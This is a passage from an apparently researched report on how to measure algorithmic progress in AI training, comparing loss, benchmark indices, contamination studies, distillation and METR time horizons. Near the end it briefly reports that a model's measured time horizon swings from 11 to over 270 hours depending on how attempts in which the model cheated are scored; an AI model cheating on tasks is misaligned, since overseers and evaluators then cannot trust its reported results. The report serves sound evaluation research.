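The choice between loss and CORE also determines which improvements count. In March 2026, changing the training dataset cut nanochat's record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The speedrun's rules would not have allowed that change. Loss and CORE can also rank models differently. Of the first three records on nanochat's leaderboard, the model with the best loss had the worst CORE score, though the differences were small enough to be noise.

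One experiment suggests that the speedrun's methods may help less with a larger model and a different measure. The speedrun's organisers scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. According to Ecosyste.ms, this cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline, a 2.5-fold saving. At 124 million parameters, the same version reached the target loss 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. The smaller gain could be due to the change in size or the change in measure. METR warns that what matters when training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion.

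### Training on the test task

A new dataset can raise a benchmark score because it makes the model more capable in general, or because it gives the model practice at that kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of a benchmark during training, for example by adding question-and-answer data or choosing a data mix that leads to good scores on it. They don't consider this cheating, since the model never has to see the test questions.

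They took 56 base models, which are models without a separate stage of instruction tuning, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split these into models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. Then they fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is its pre-training compute and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until compute reaches a threshold, c_e, and then rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute.

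That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An advantage of θ points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(θ/α), where α is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in compute. If α were 20, an invented value, the 7 points would be equivalent to 2.2 times the compute and the 19 points to 8.9 times. Researchers would normally call this algorithmic progress.

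Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues next fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The newer models' advantage fell to half a percentage point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

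Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers used only older models and tuned a copy of each on the task data. The tuned copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the gap between new and old models. Tuning both groups again removed the gap.

The other experiment changed the form of the questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, researchers usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. When they ran MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' lead nearly disappeared. Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both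 formats. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without having much more knowledge.

The effect on a halving time could be very large. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise above chance at around 10^22 FLOP. After the models were tuned on 64,000 examples, it began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. If the fixed score were "just better than guessing", the measured compute needed would fall more than 15-fold because of tuning that itself took very little compute.

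Some of the newer models' lead was real if better data counts as algorithmic progress, as it does in most estimates. The tuning data for mathematics came partly from recent research, so giving it to old models gives them some of the progress that the study is trying to measure. Practice at mathematics problems is also useful in a way that practice at picking answer letters isn't, because people want models that can solve those problems. The results still undermine the inference from a cheaper MMLU score to cheaper capability in general. They also suggest that developers could have reached some of these scores years earlier, with the compute they had, if they had prepared their models for the test.

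The sample contains no recent reasoning models, but a follow-up gives similar evidence. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), fine-tuned models beat their base models by 27 points on average. After the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the base models familiar with the task, the average gap nearly disappeared. Some models trained on the outputs of stronger ones still seemed to outperform their base models.

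In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho takes the milder view that tuning for benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical about fast progress, because models generalise to some extent. He says he wishes he could be more precise. Comparing a model's results across many benchmarks can help detect such tuning, which a single score can't show.

### Leaked questions

Contamination is a more direct problem. Benchmark questions and answers often circulate online, so they can end up in training data, and a model may then repeat an answer instead of working it out. One way to check is to write a new test as close as possible to the old one and see whether scores drop.

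Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. Human writers produced 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Of these, 1,205 remained after other people had checked and solved them and the researchers had matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

A drop in scores would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the researchers also tested both sets on people. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new test was perhaps slightly easier.

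Some models still lost up to 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of those from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems at almost every size. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Mistral's largest model lost little. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept benchmark problems out of the training data for its largest model alone. They think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen some of them before.

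Leaked questions probably caused only part of the drops in score. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that it was in their training data, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or the feedback they used in training may have contained information about the solutions.

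Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems in GSM1k but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. On the S-shaped curve with a slope of one, 6 points near the middle correspond to about a 1.7-fold difference in compute. Contamination of that size would bias a halving time, but it is too small to account for a 10-fold or larger reduction in compute. Near the ceiling, the same 6 points would correspond to a much larger difference. GSM1k also controls only for leaked or overfitted questions. A model trained intensively on school mathematics would do well on both tests, even if it were poor at everything else.

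### Faulty tests

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model's solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

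That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a model that had never seen the tasks could score at most about 84%, so a score of 80% would be close to saturation. With the slope used earlier, going from 80% to 82% takes 1.3 times the compute if the ceiling is 100%, but about five times if it is 84%. A researcher who didn't know about the faulty tests would therefore greatly underestimate the compute needed to gain those two points. A model that had memorised the accepted solutions could score above the ceiling without being any better at programming.

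Epoch AI also had to correct FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. A new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. A wrong official answer mostly lowers the scores of strong models, since weak ones would have failed the problem anyway, so such errors can hide progress. A score of 50% on the new version represents a different level of capability from 50% on the old one, so to measure a halving time across both versions, someone would have to rerun the older models on the corrected problems.

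## Holding an index of many benchmarks fixed

Holding a capability index fixed eases two problems with single benchmarks. Preparing a model for one test raises the index only a little, and harder tests can still measure progress after models reach the ceiling of an easy one. But somebody has to decide how to combine the tests, and that decision affects the halving time.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

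The simplest index is an average of scores, but averages are only comparable if every model takes the same tests. Over several years that rarely happens. Few people run new models on the tests of 2020, and models from 2020 would score close to zero on many of today's. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues get round this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from whatever scores exist. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date, grew out of this method. It assumes that

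score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On Epoch AI's published scale, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

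Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores do not matter much as long as the benchmarks have models in common, because a model's scores on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is. For this reason, they left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

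The scores alone can't determine the scale. Only the difference between C and D enters the equation, so adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore anchor the scale to WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the first version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, has 2.65. The equation then predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

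These units are arbitrary, but they do not affect the halving time. As the next calculation shows, the yearly saving depends on a ratio of two quantities in the same units, so the units cancel.

A bigger assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't, since some developers' models are better at code or images than their index value implies. But they use one number because it is simple and predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores is 0.71 (1 would be a perfect fit). The index also depends on which benchmarks exist. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice. But when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the yearly rise in the best models' capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases, compared with 0.55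 when all benchmarks were included.

### From capability to compute

To get from capability to compute, Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. Rearranging gives F = e^((C − b)/k). If C stays fixed while b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of

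r = e^(Δb/k)

It is hard to tell k and b apart because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Models in a family that share a training recipe have the same b, so the slope of capability against ln F within the family is k. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability.

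Once they had k, they could calculate b for every model with a known training compute. Among the models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which means it halved every 4.7 months.

That result rests on a k from just twelve models, four in each family. Using one family at a time gives very different answers:

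| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

(The values of k and b in the table are rounded, which is why the last row does not work out exactly.)

The estimate is so sensitive because k enters the calculation twice. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, and the central estimates imply that their training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. If k is small, the extra compute explains less of the gain, so b has to explain more. The formula then divides that larger rise in b by the smaller k. Combining the two steps gives

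r = e^(0.55/k) / 4.5

which comes to 3.5 for a k of 0.20 and 22 for a k of 0.12, close to the table. A difference of 0.08 in one slope is enough to change the halving time from about half a year to under three months.

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result because they don't know why its k is so low. As far as they know, the smaller models in that family did not learn from the larger ones' outputs. They kept the result because they had no strong reason to drop it. The other two families have an average k of 0.19, which gives about 4× in the formula above. So LLaMA 3.1 accounts for much of the gap between this study's estimate and the 3× a year that people quote for perplexity.

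Like the perplexity study, the equation assumes that the saving is the same at every scale, which here means that k never changes. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption.

### Other estimates from the same index

Ho and colleagues also tried other methods on the same capability scores:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from model families, models with record capability | 6× | 1× to 50× |
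| k from model families, models with record b | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models, models with record capability | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| k from all models, models with record b | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct comparison within capability bands | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

The rows for "record b" track the models with the best methods for their date, whether or not they were the most capable. A developer trying to catch up cheaply would want to copy these models, and their b improved faster than that of the capability leaders.

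Estimating k from all models avoids relying on only twelve of them, but it brings back the original problem. A line fitted to models from every year attributes some of the gain from better methods to compute. As Ho and colleagues point out, this makes the estimate of k too high (0.22 here) and the estimated rate of progress too low.

The ordinary regression includes the release date as a second variable, so in principle it can separate the effect of compute from the effect of date. But compute and date rise together, so small changes in the data can shift the estimated effect from one to the other. The regression estimates the saving at 20× a year. The intervals of 2.6× to 4.8× and 7× to 40× do not overlap, although both come from the same capability scores, so at least one of them must greatly understate the uncertainty about the rate of progress.

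Direct comparison does not use k. It applies the "lines on a graph" approach to bands of capability 0.3 units wide, such as 0.8 to 1.1, with at least three models on each line. Ten bands gave results, with yearly falls of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400×. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300×, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which covers mostly the same capabilities, gave 10×. Ho and colleagues consider the method "quite unreliable" and put it in an appendix.

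The width of the bands is part of the problem. At a k of 0.168, the bottom and top of a 0.3-unit band differ by a factor of six in compute, or about a year of progress. If an early model sits near the top and a later one near the bottom, the fit will show a saving even if methods have not improved. Narrower bands would reduce this problem but contain fewer models.

### Scher's least-compute lines

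MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), by Aaron Scher, uses direct comparison as its main method and is the source of the "60×" at the top of the range that Barnett cites. Scher argues that lack of data is a poor reason to put direct comparison in an appendix when the preferred method estimates k from only twelve models.

He measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), which at the time was a plain average of ten benchmarks. He takes compute from Epoch AI's estimates, with a few corrections. He sets a threshold at every fifth point of the index. For each threshold, he finds the models that reached or exceeded it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in compute.

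| AAII score to reach | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute | Range when one model is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |

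Scher weighted these thresholds by his own judgement and averaged their slopes, getting 57× a year, a halving time of about two months. The median slope across these and three higher thresholds, which have only two models each, is 16× a year, a halving time of about three months.

The gap between 57 and 16 comes largely from the threshold at 45. Without that threshold, Scher's weights would give about 25×. The line for that threshold covers less than seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used far less compute. As Scher says, the field did not make a tenfold improvement in that week. He prefers to report both averages, but the median is safer to use.

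Thresholds also differ from bands because they include every model above them, however far above. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because the weaker models before it lack either a score or a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3, but its training compute is unknown. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts with the compute of a much better model, which makes the fall look too fast. The end of a line can make the fall look too slow, because a recent model that scores well above the threshold could have reached it with less compute.

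### Outliers and short gaps

One commenter on Scher's post objected that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models with a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. Such models are easy to improve on, so the commenter thought that catching up with Grok or Llama should be estimated separately from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter then withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but noted that the change was still large for so few data points.

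As a more general check, shown in the last column of the table, Scher removed one model at a time from each line, recalculated which models had used the least compute, and refitted the slope. In most rows the slowest result is still 8× a year or more, so he concludes that outliers are not the main reason for the fast rates. This is a reasonable argument against a true figure of 3× for the AAII, but it gives much less support to any particular figure, since at four of the nine thresholds the fastest result is at least 9,000×.

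Removing single models also can't correct an error that affects the whole line. The method selects the models with the lowest compute, so it favors those whose compute is underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models. Scher found and corrected the obvious cases, but smaller errors will remain.

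Even with perfect data, a record low can fall without any progress, because more models mean more chances of an unusually efficient one. Mertens and colleagues found very large differences in efficiency between individual models, with a factor of 186 in compute between the 10th and 90th percentiles on mathematics questions. If efficiency followed a bell curve with that spread (on a logarithmic scale), the most efficient of 80 models would use about a sixth of the compute of the most efficient of 10, even if all 80 came out on the same day.

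The comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5, which implied a fall of 5^12× a year, is an extreme case of another problem. A difference in efficiency between developers can look like progress over time, and the closer together their models come out, the faster that progress appears. If two equally capable models come out m months apart and the second uses a fraction 1/q of the compute, the yearly rate is q^(12/m). Suppose one developer's methods are five times as efficient as another's, and neither is improving. If the more efficient developer's model comes out a month after the other's, the apparent rate is 5^12× a year. If it comes out a year later, the rate is 5× a year, and if it comes out four years later, about 1.5× a year.

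Scher's data have the same problem. When he includes models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 becomes the first model to reach a score of 50. The line for that score has three models, spans two months, and falls 26 quadrillion× a year. He left these models out of his main analysis and gave thresholds of 50 and above no weight in the average. That was sensible, though deciding how long a line must be before its slope is meaningful takes judgement.

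Another weakness is that the developers of some important models do not disclose their compute. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3, would have reached Grok 3's level first, and may well have used less compute. If so, starting that line with o1 would make the fall slower.

### Estimated scores and later preparation

Artificial Analysis labels some AAII scores for older models as estimates but doesn't explain how it arrived at them. Scher could not filter them out automatically. If those scores are too low, the line for a given threshold will begin too late or with the wrong model. He says the scores look plausible and the results hold up without the oldest models. Starting from July 2024, the median is 17× and the weighted average is 71×.

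Scher has less of an answer to the objection that newer models have had more preparation for the tests. The AAII included tests that did not exist in 2023, and some of them measured skills that few developers were training for then, such as using software tools over many steps. Scher accepts that such preparation and leaked questions are important limitations, but he thinks an index of up-to-date tests suits people who want to know how cheaply they will be able to train a useful model next year. This defence is weaker for people who want to know when others will match an older model's abilities, because the newer tests may measure things that nobody asked of the older model.

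The analysis also uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting and counts only pre-training compute. A model that writes thousands of words before answering can reach a given score with less training compute, but it takes more compute to run. Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous uses, where the cost of running a model is usually small. He also estimates that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most models in the data.

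Nearly all of these problems make progress look faster than it is. He estimates catch-up progress at 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, which is wider than most of the disagreement about his method. As a check, he also compared two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models and found a similar rate.

### Whether distilled models count

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis. They wanted to know how capability depends on the compute in a model's final training run, and a distilled model also benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT but took 3% as much compute to train. That is a 33-fold saving for somebody who already has BERT, but somebody who has to train BERT first needs 103% of the original compute.

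Scher sees no principled reason to leave such models out of an estimate of catch-up progress. Developers use existing models to train new ones and will keep doing so, which makes the saving real for them. He allows for exceptions where developers can't use the stronger model, and mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

Scher's position makes sense for predicting how soon a small group could match a publicly available model. The same rate would be wrong for a model that its developer keeps private. Predicting how fast the best models will improve also requires a separate halving time, because distillation needs a teacher that has already reached the level in question.

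Either rule is also hard to apply consistently, because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Ho and colleagues suspect that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, one of the leading models in their data, from GPT-4.5. Many recent models also train on text that other models wrote, and nobody outside the companies knows how much.

Including distilled models makes little difference to the estimate from the *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* data. It adds a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, and lowers the average k slightly, to 0.1625. With these models included, Ho and colleagues report a saving of about 5× a year instead of 6×. (Their rounded figures, with b rising by 0.3 a year, would give slightly more than 6.) Distillation could still save a lot of compute, because if their list of distilled models is incomplete, the "undistilled" group already includes some of the savings.

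### A test for benchmark gaming

Ho and colleagues also tested whether developers' preparation for particular benchmarks inflates the index. They counted a benchmark as "optimised for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, then repeated this with different anchor benchmarks.

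Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had reported. To see whether chance could explain this, Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the gap each time. Random splits often produced gaps about as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, so the difference is not statistically significant.

If the 0.12 units were real, they would correspond to a one-off error of a factor of e^(0.12/0.168), or about 2, in compute. Suppose developers did no such preparation at the start of a two-year period and all of it by the end. An apparent fall of 6× a year, or 36× in total, would then really be 18× in total, or about 4.2× a year. The effect on the yearly rate would be smaller over a longer period, and zero if developers had prepared equally at the start and the end.

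That somewhat reassures users of the index, but the test is not strong. A developer can report a score without having trained for the benchmark, and can train for a type of question that appears in both groups. For example, if models had practised multiple-choice tests in general, as experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest, the capability estimates from both groups could be too high and the gap between them would still be small.

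### When the index itself changes

Scher made a prediction that would have been a good test of his estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that, one year later, the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 times less, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter who had criticised his method predicted 3 × 10^23, about 13 times less, with a narrower interval.

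Artificial Analysis then changed the index to include harder tests, because the leading models had come close to the maximum on some of the old ones. According to VentureBeat, the top models scored 50 or below on the new version, 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version.

Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index again in June, when it upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to tasks that take many steps. An update in August replaced the models that grade answers, which raised scores slightly. After that update, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the forecast's 65 is read literally as a score on this version of the index, no model had reached it the month before the forecast fell due, however much compute its developer had used.

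By November 2026 the index had reached version 5.0.1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests, with weights from 5% to 15%. One of them, AA-Briefcase, rates models partly by comparing their work with each other's. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, but says it may change the reference values as models improve. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the scores, records the date of each copy for this reason.

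The forecast can still be resolved in principle, by running efficient models from 2026 on the ten old tests, with the old prompts and graders, and estimating how much compute each model took to train. Nobody seems to have published such results. Finding which models match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current index would be easier, since it only requires scores on one version, but it would answer a different question. A small model could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the old exam questions and still do worse on the new practical tasks, or the reverse.

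New tests affect the ECI less because it assigns a harder benchmark a higher difficulty, so adding one does not automatically lower every model's capability. Each new fit can still shift older models' scores a little, and in November 2026 Epoch AI announced a change to the statistical method behind the index. A study that fixes an ECI value should therefore take all its scores from one edition. It should also allow for the uncertainty in each score. For example, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini an ECI of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0.

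### The search for a newer estimate

No new estimate of the compute saved at a fixed ECI seems to have come out in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists its work on the subject up to September, contains none. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) combines four earlier estimates of efficiency progress, but they hold fixed image-classification accuracy, language-model performance in pre-training, or the score on GPQA Diamond. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still takes the relation between compute and the ECI from Ho and colleagues and from Epoch AI's 2025 work.

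A rough calculation shows that the published figures settle little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts k at about 6.5 on the published ECI scale, so ten times as much compute adds about 15 points. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. If methods stayed the same, compute would have to grow e^(14/6.5)-fold, or about 8.6-fold, each year to produce that rise.

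How much of this 8.6× annual growth is algorithmic progress depends on how fast training compute grew. *Trends in AI* gives 5× a year for leading language models since 2020, which would leave 1.7× for algorithmic progress. But Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute had not grown at all, the whole 8.6× would be algorithmic progress. The halving time could therefore be anything from four months to well over a year, before allowing for error in k. Narrowing that range would require compute figures that the leading developers mostly don't publish.

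## Holding practical usefulness fixed

A fourth way to define "the same capability" is equal success on the work people want done, at an acceptable cost of use. Anyone who uses this definition has to choose the tasks, decide who judges whether a task is finished, and set a limit on the cost of each attempt. Most benchmarks contain only tasks that a program can grade, and set no limit on cost.

Researchers measure usefulness by the length of the tasks a model can complete, by asking people to review its work, or by the price of a completed task. Only task length seems to have produced an estimate of how fast training compute needs are falling.

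### Time horizon

METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The model itself may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

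The required success rate is part of the definition. With a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 (an invented value), the model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 95% of three-minute tasks. Somebody who can't easily check the results may care more about the 95% horizon than the 50% one. If β is the same for every model, the horizons at all success rates grow at the same rate and give the same halving time. If newer models are also more consistent on short tasks, the 95% horizon grows faster than the 50% one.

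Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, and its unit means the same thing for old and new models. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

### From a horizon to a halving time

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relate the horizon to training compute. They assume that

ln Y = α + γ(ln A + ln C)

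Y is the horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better methods multiply that compute. For models that share a method, plotting ln Y against ln C should give a straight line with slope γ.

They tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fits the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.91, which rises to 0.95 after a correction for how these families were scaled up. For example, the Llama models all trained on the same text, so the larger ones did not have the best balance of size and data.

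The slope is about 0.454. Ten times as much compute therefore makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute. Rearranging the equation gives the rate of algorithmic progress:

yearly growth in ln A = (yearly growth in ln Y) / γ − yearly growth in ln C

The natural log of a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, so without better methods, training compute would have had to grow almost 14-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ln A grew by 1.265 a year, which implies that compute grew about 3.9-fold a year and better methods made up the difference.

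So the compute needed for a fixed horizon fell by a factor of about 3.5 a year, which means it halved every 6.6 months. The 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37 a year, equivalent to halving times of about a year to a little over two months.

Whitfill and colleagues point out that this is close to the 3× a year found for perplexity, and that their estimate includes post-training. With intervals this wide, the agreement could easily be a coincidence. They also derived the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores instead of running METR's tasks, and ran those tasks on the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does.

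The line also flattens slightly at the top. If γ is smaller for the largest models, methods have improved faster than estimated. A γ of 0.35, for instance, would give 7.7× a year.

The paper mainly aims to forecast what happens if compute grows more slowly. It assumes that researchers find better methods by running experiments, so algorithmic progress depends on how fast the compute for experiments grows. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, the paper forecasts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029.

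If that is right, a halving time measured while compute is growing quickly will be too short to apply to periods of slower growth. The assumption also rules out a scenario that some researchers take seriously, in which AI systems do enough of the research to speed up progress without extra compute.

### The top of the scale

In May 2026 METR said that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks in a set, its horizon depends on a few failures or on extending the curve beyond the longest task.

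The scoring of cheating can make an even larger difference. METR's time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. With a slope of 0.454, that 25-fold difference in horizon corresponds to a more than 1,000-fold difference in training compute, which is too wide to determine when a cheaper model has caught up.

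These problems mainly affect the newest models. A study of catch-up progress can fix the horizon at one hour, which is well within METR's range, and look for the least training compute needed to reach it. It would still have to treat cheating the same way for every model.

### Whether an index can stand in for usefulness

Measuring horizons is expensive, while benchmark scores are often already available. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests whether its capability index can predict the horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest:

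horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

C is the model's capability. The predicted horizon is about four minutes for the first GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and three hours for GPT-5 (C = 2.65).

The R² is 0.85, which is higher than for most single benchmarks. GPQA Diamond alone gives 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data is 0.62. FrontierMath reaches 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified has a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average, even though it might seem the closest match to METR's software tasks.

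With an R² of 0.85, models with the same index value can have substantially different horizons, so it can matter which of the two a study holds fixed. Suppose the logarithms of the horizons have a standard deviation of 1.5, an invented but plausible figure. The typical error would then be a factor of 1.8 in the horizon, equivalent to a factor of 3.6 in training compute at a slope of 0.454.

The correlation also comes partly from the passage of time. Newer models have both higher index values and longer horizons, so the two would be correlated even if the index missed much of what long tasks require. A stricter test would compare models released within a few months of each other.

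METR mostly grades its tasks automatically, so the mapping mainly shows that one set of tests can predict another. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism, and that researchers use different prompts, tools and inference budgets than customers do. Their index also leaves out price and speed.

The mapping does allow a comparison with Whitfill and colleagues' slope. In the *Rosetta Stone* estimates, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of ln C, so the log of the horizon rises by 3.69 × 0.168, or 0.62. The table shows the yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed horizon with each slope, if training compute grows by 3.9× a year:

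| Yearly growth of the horizon | Slope of 0.454 | Slope of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× (doubling every seven months) | 3.5× | 1.8× |
| 10× | 41× | 11× |

The 10× in the last row comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The commentary estimates growth before 2024 at about 3× a year and predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

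The table is only a rough guide to the recent period, because both slopes come from model families without reasoning training and compute growth may have changed. But it shows that 3.5× a year describes the older trend. Applying that rate to the faster trend would probably underestimate recent progress a lot.

### Passing the tests and finishing the job

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic grading with human review on real software work. It used 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

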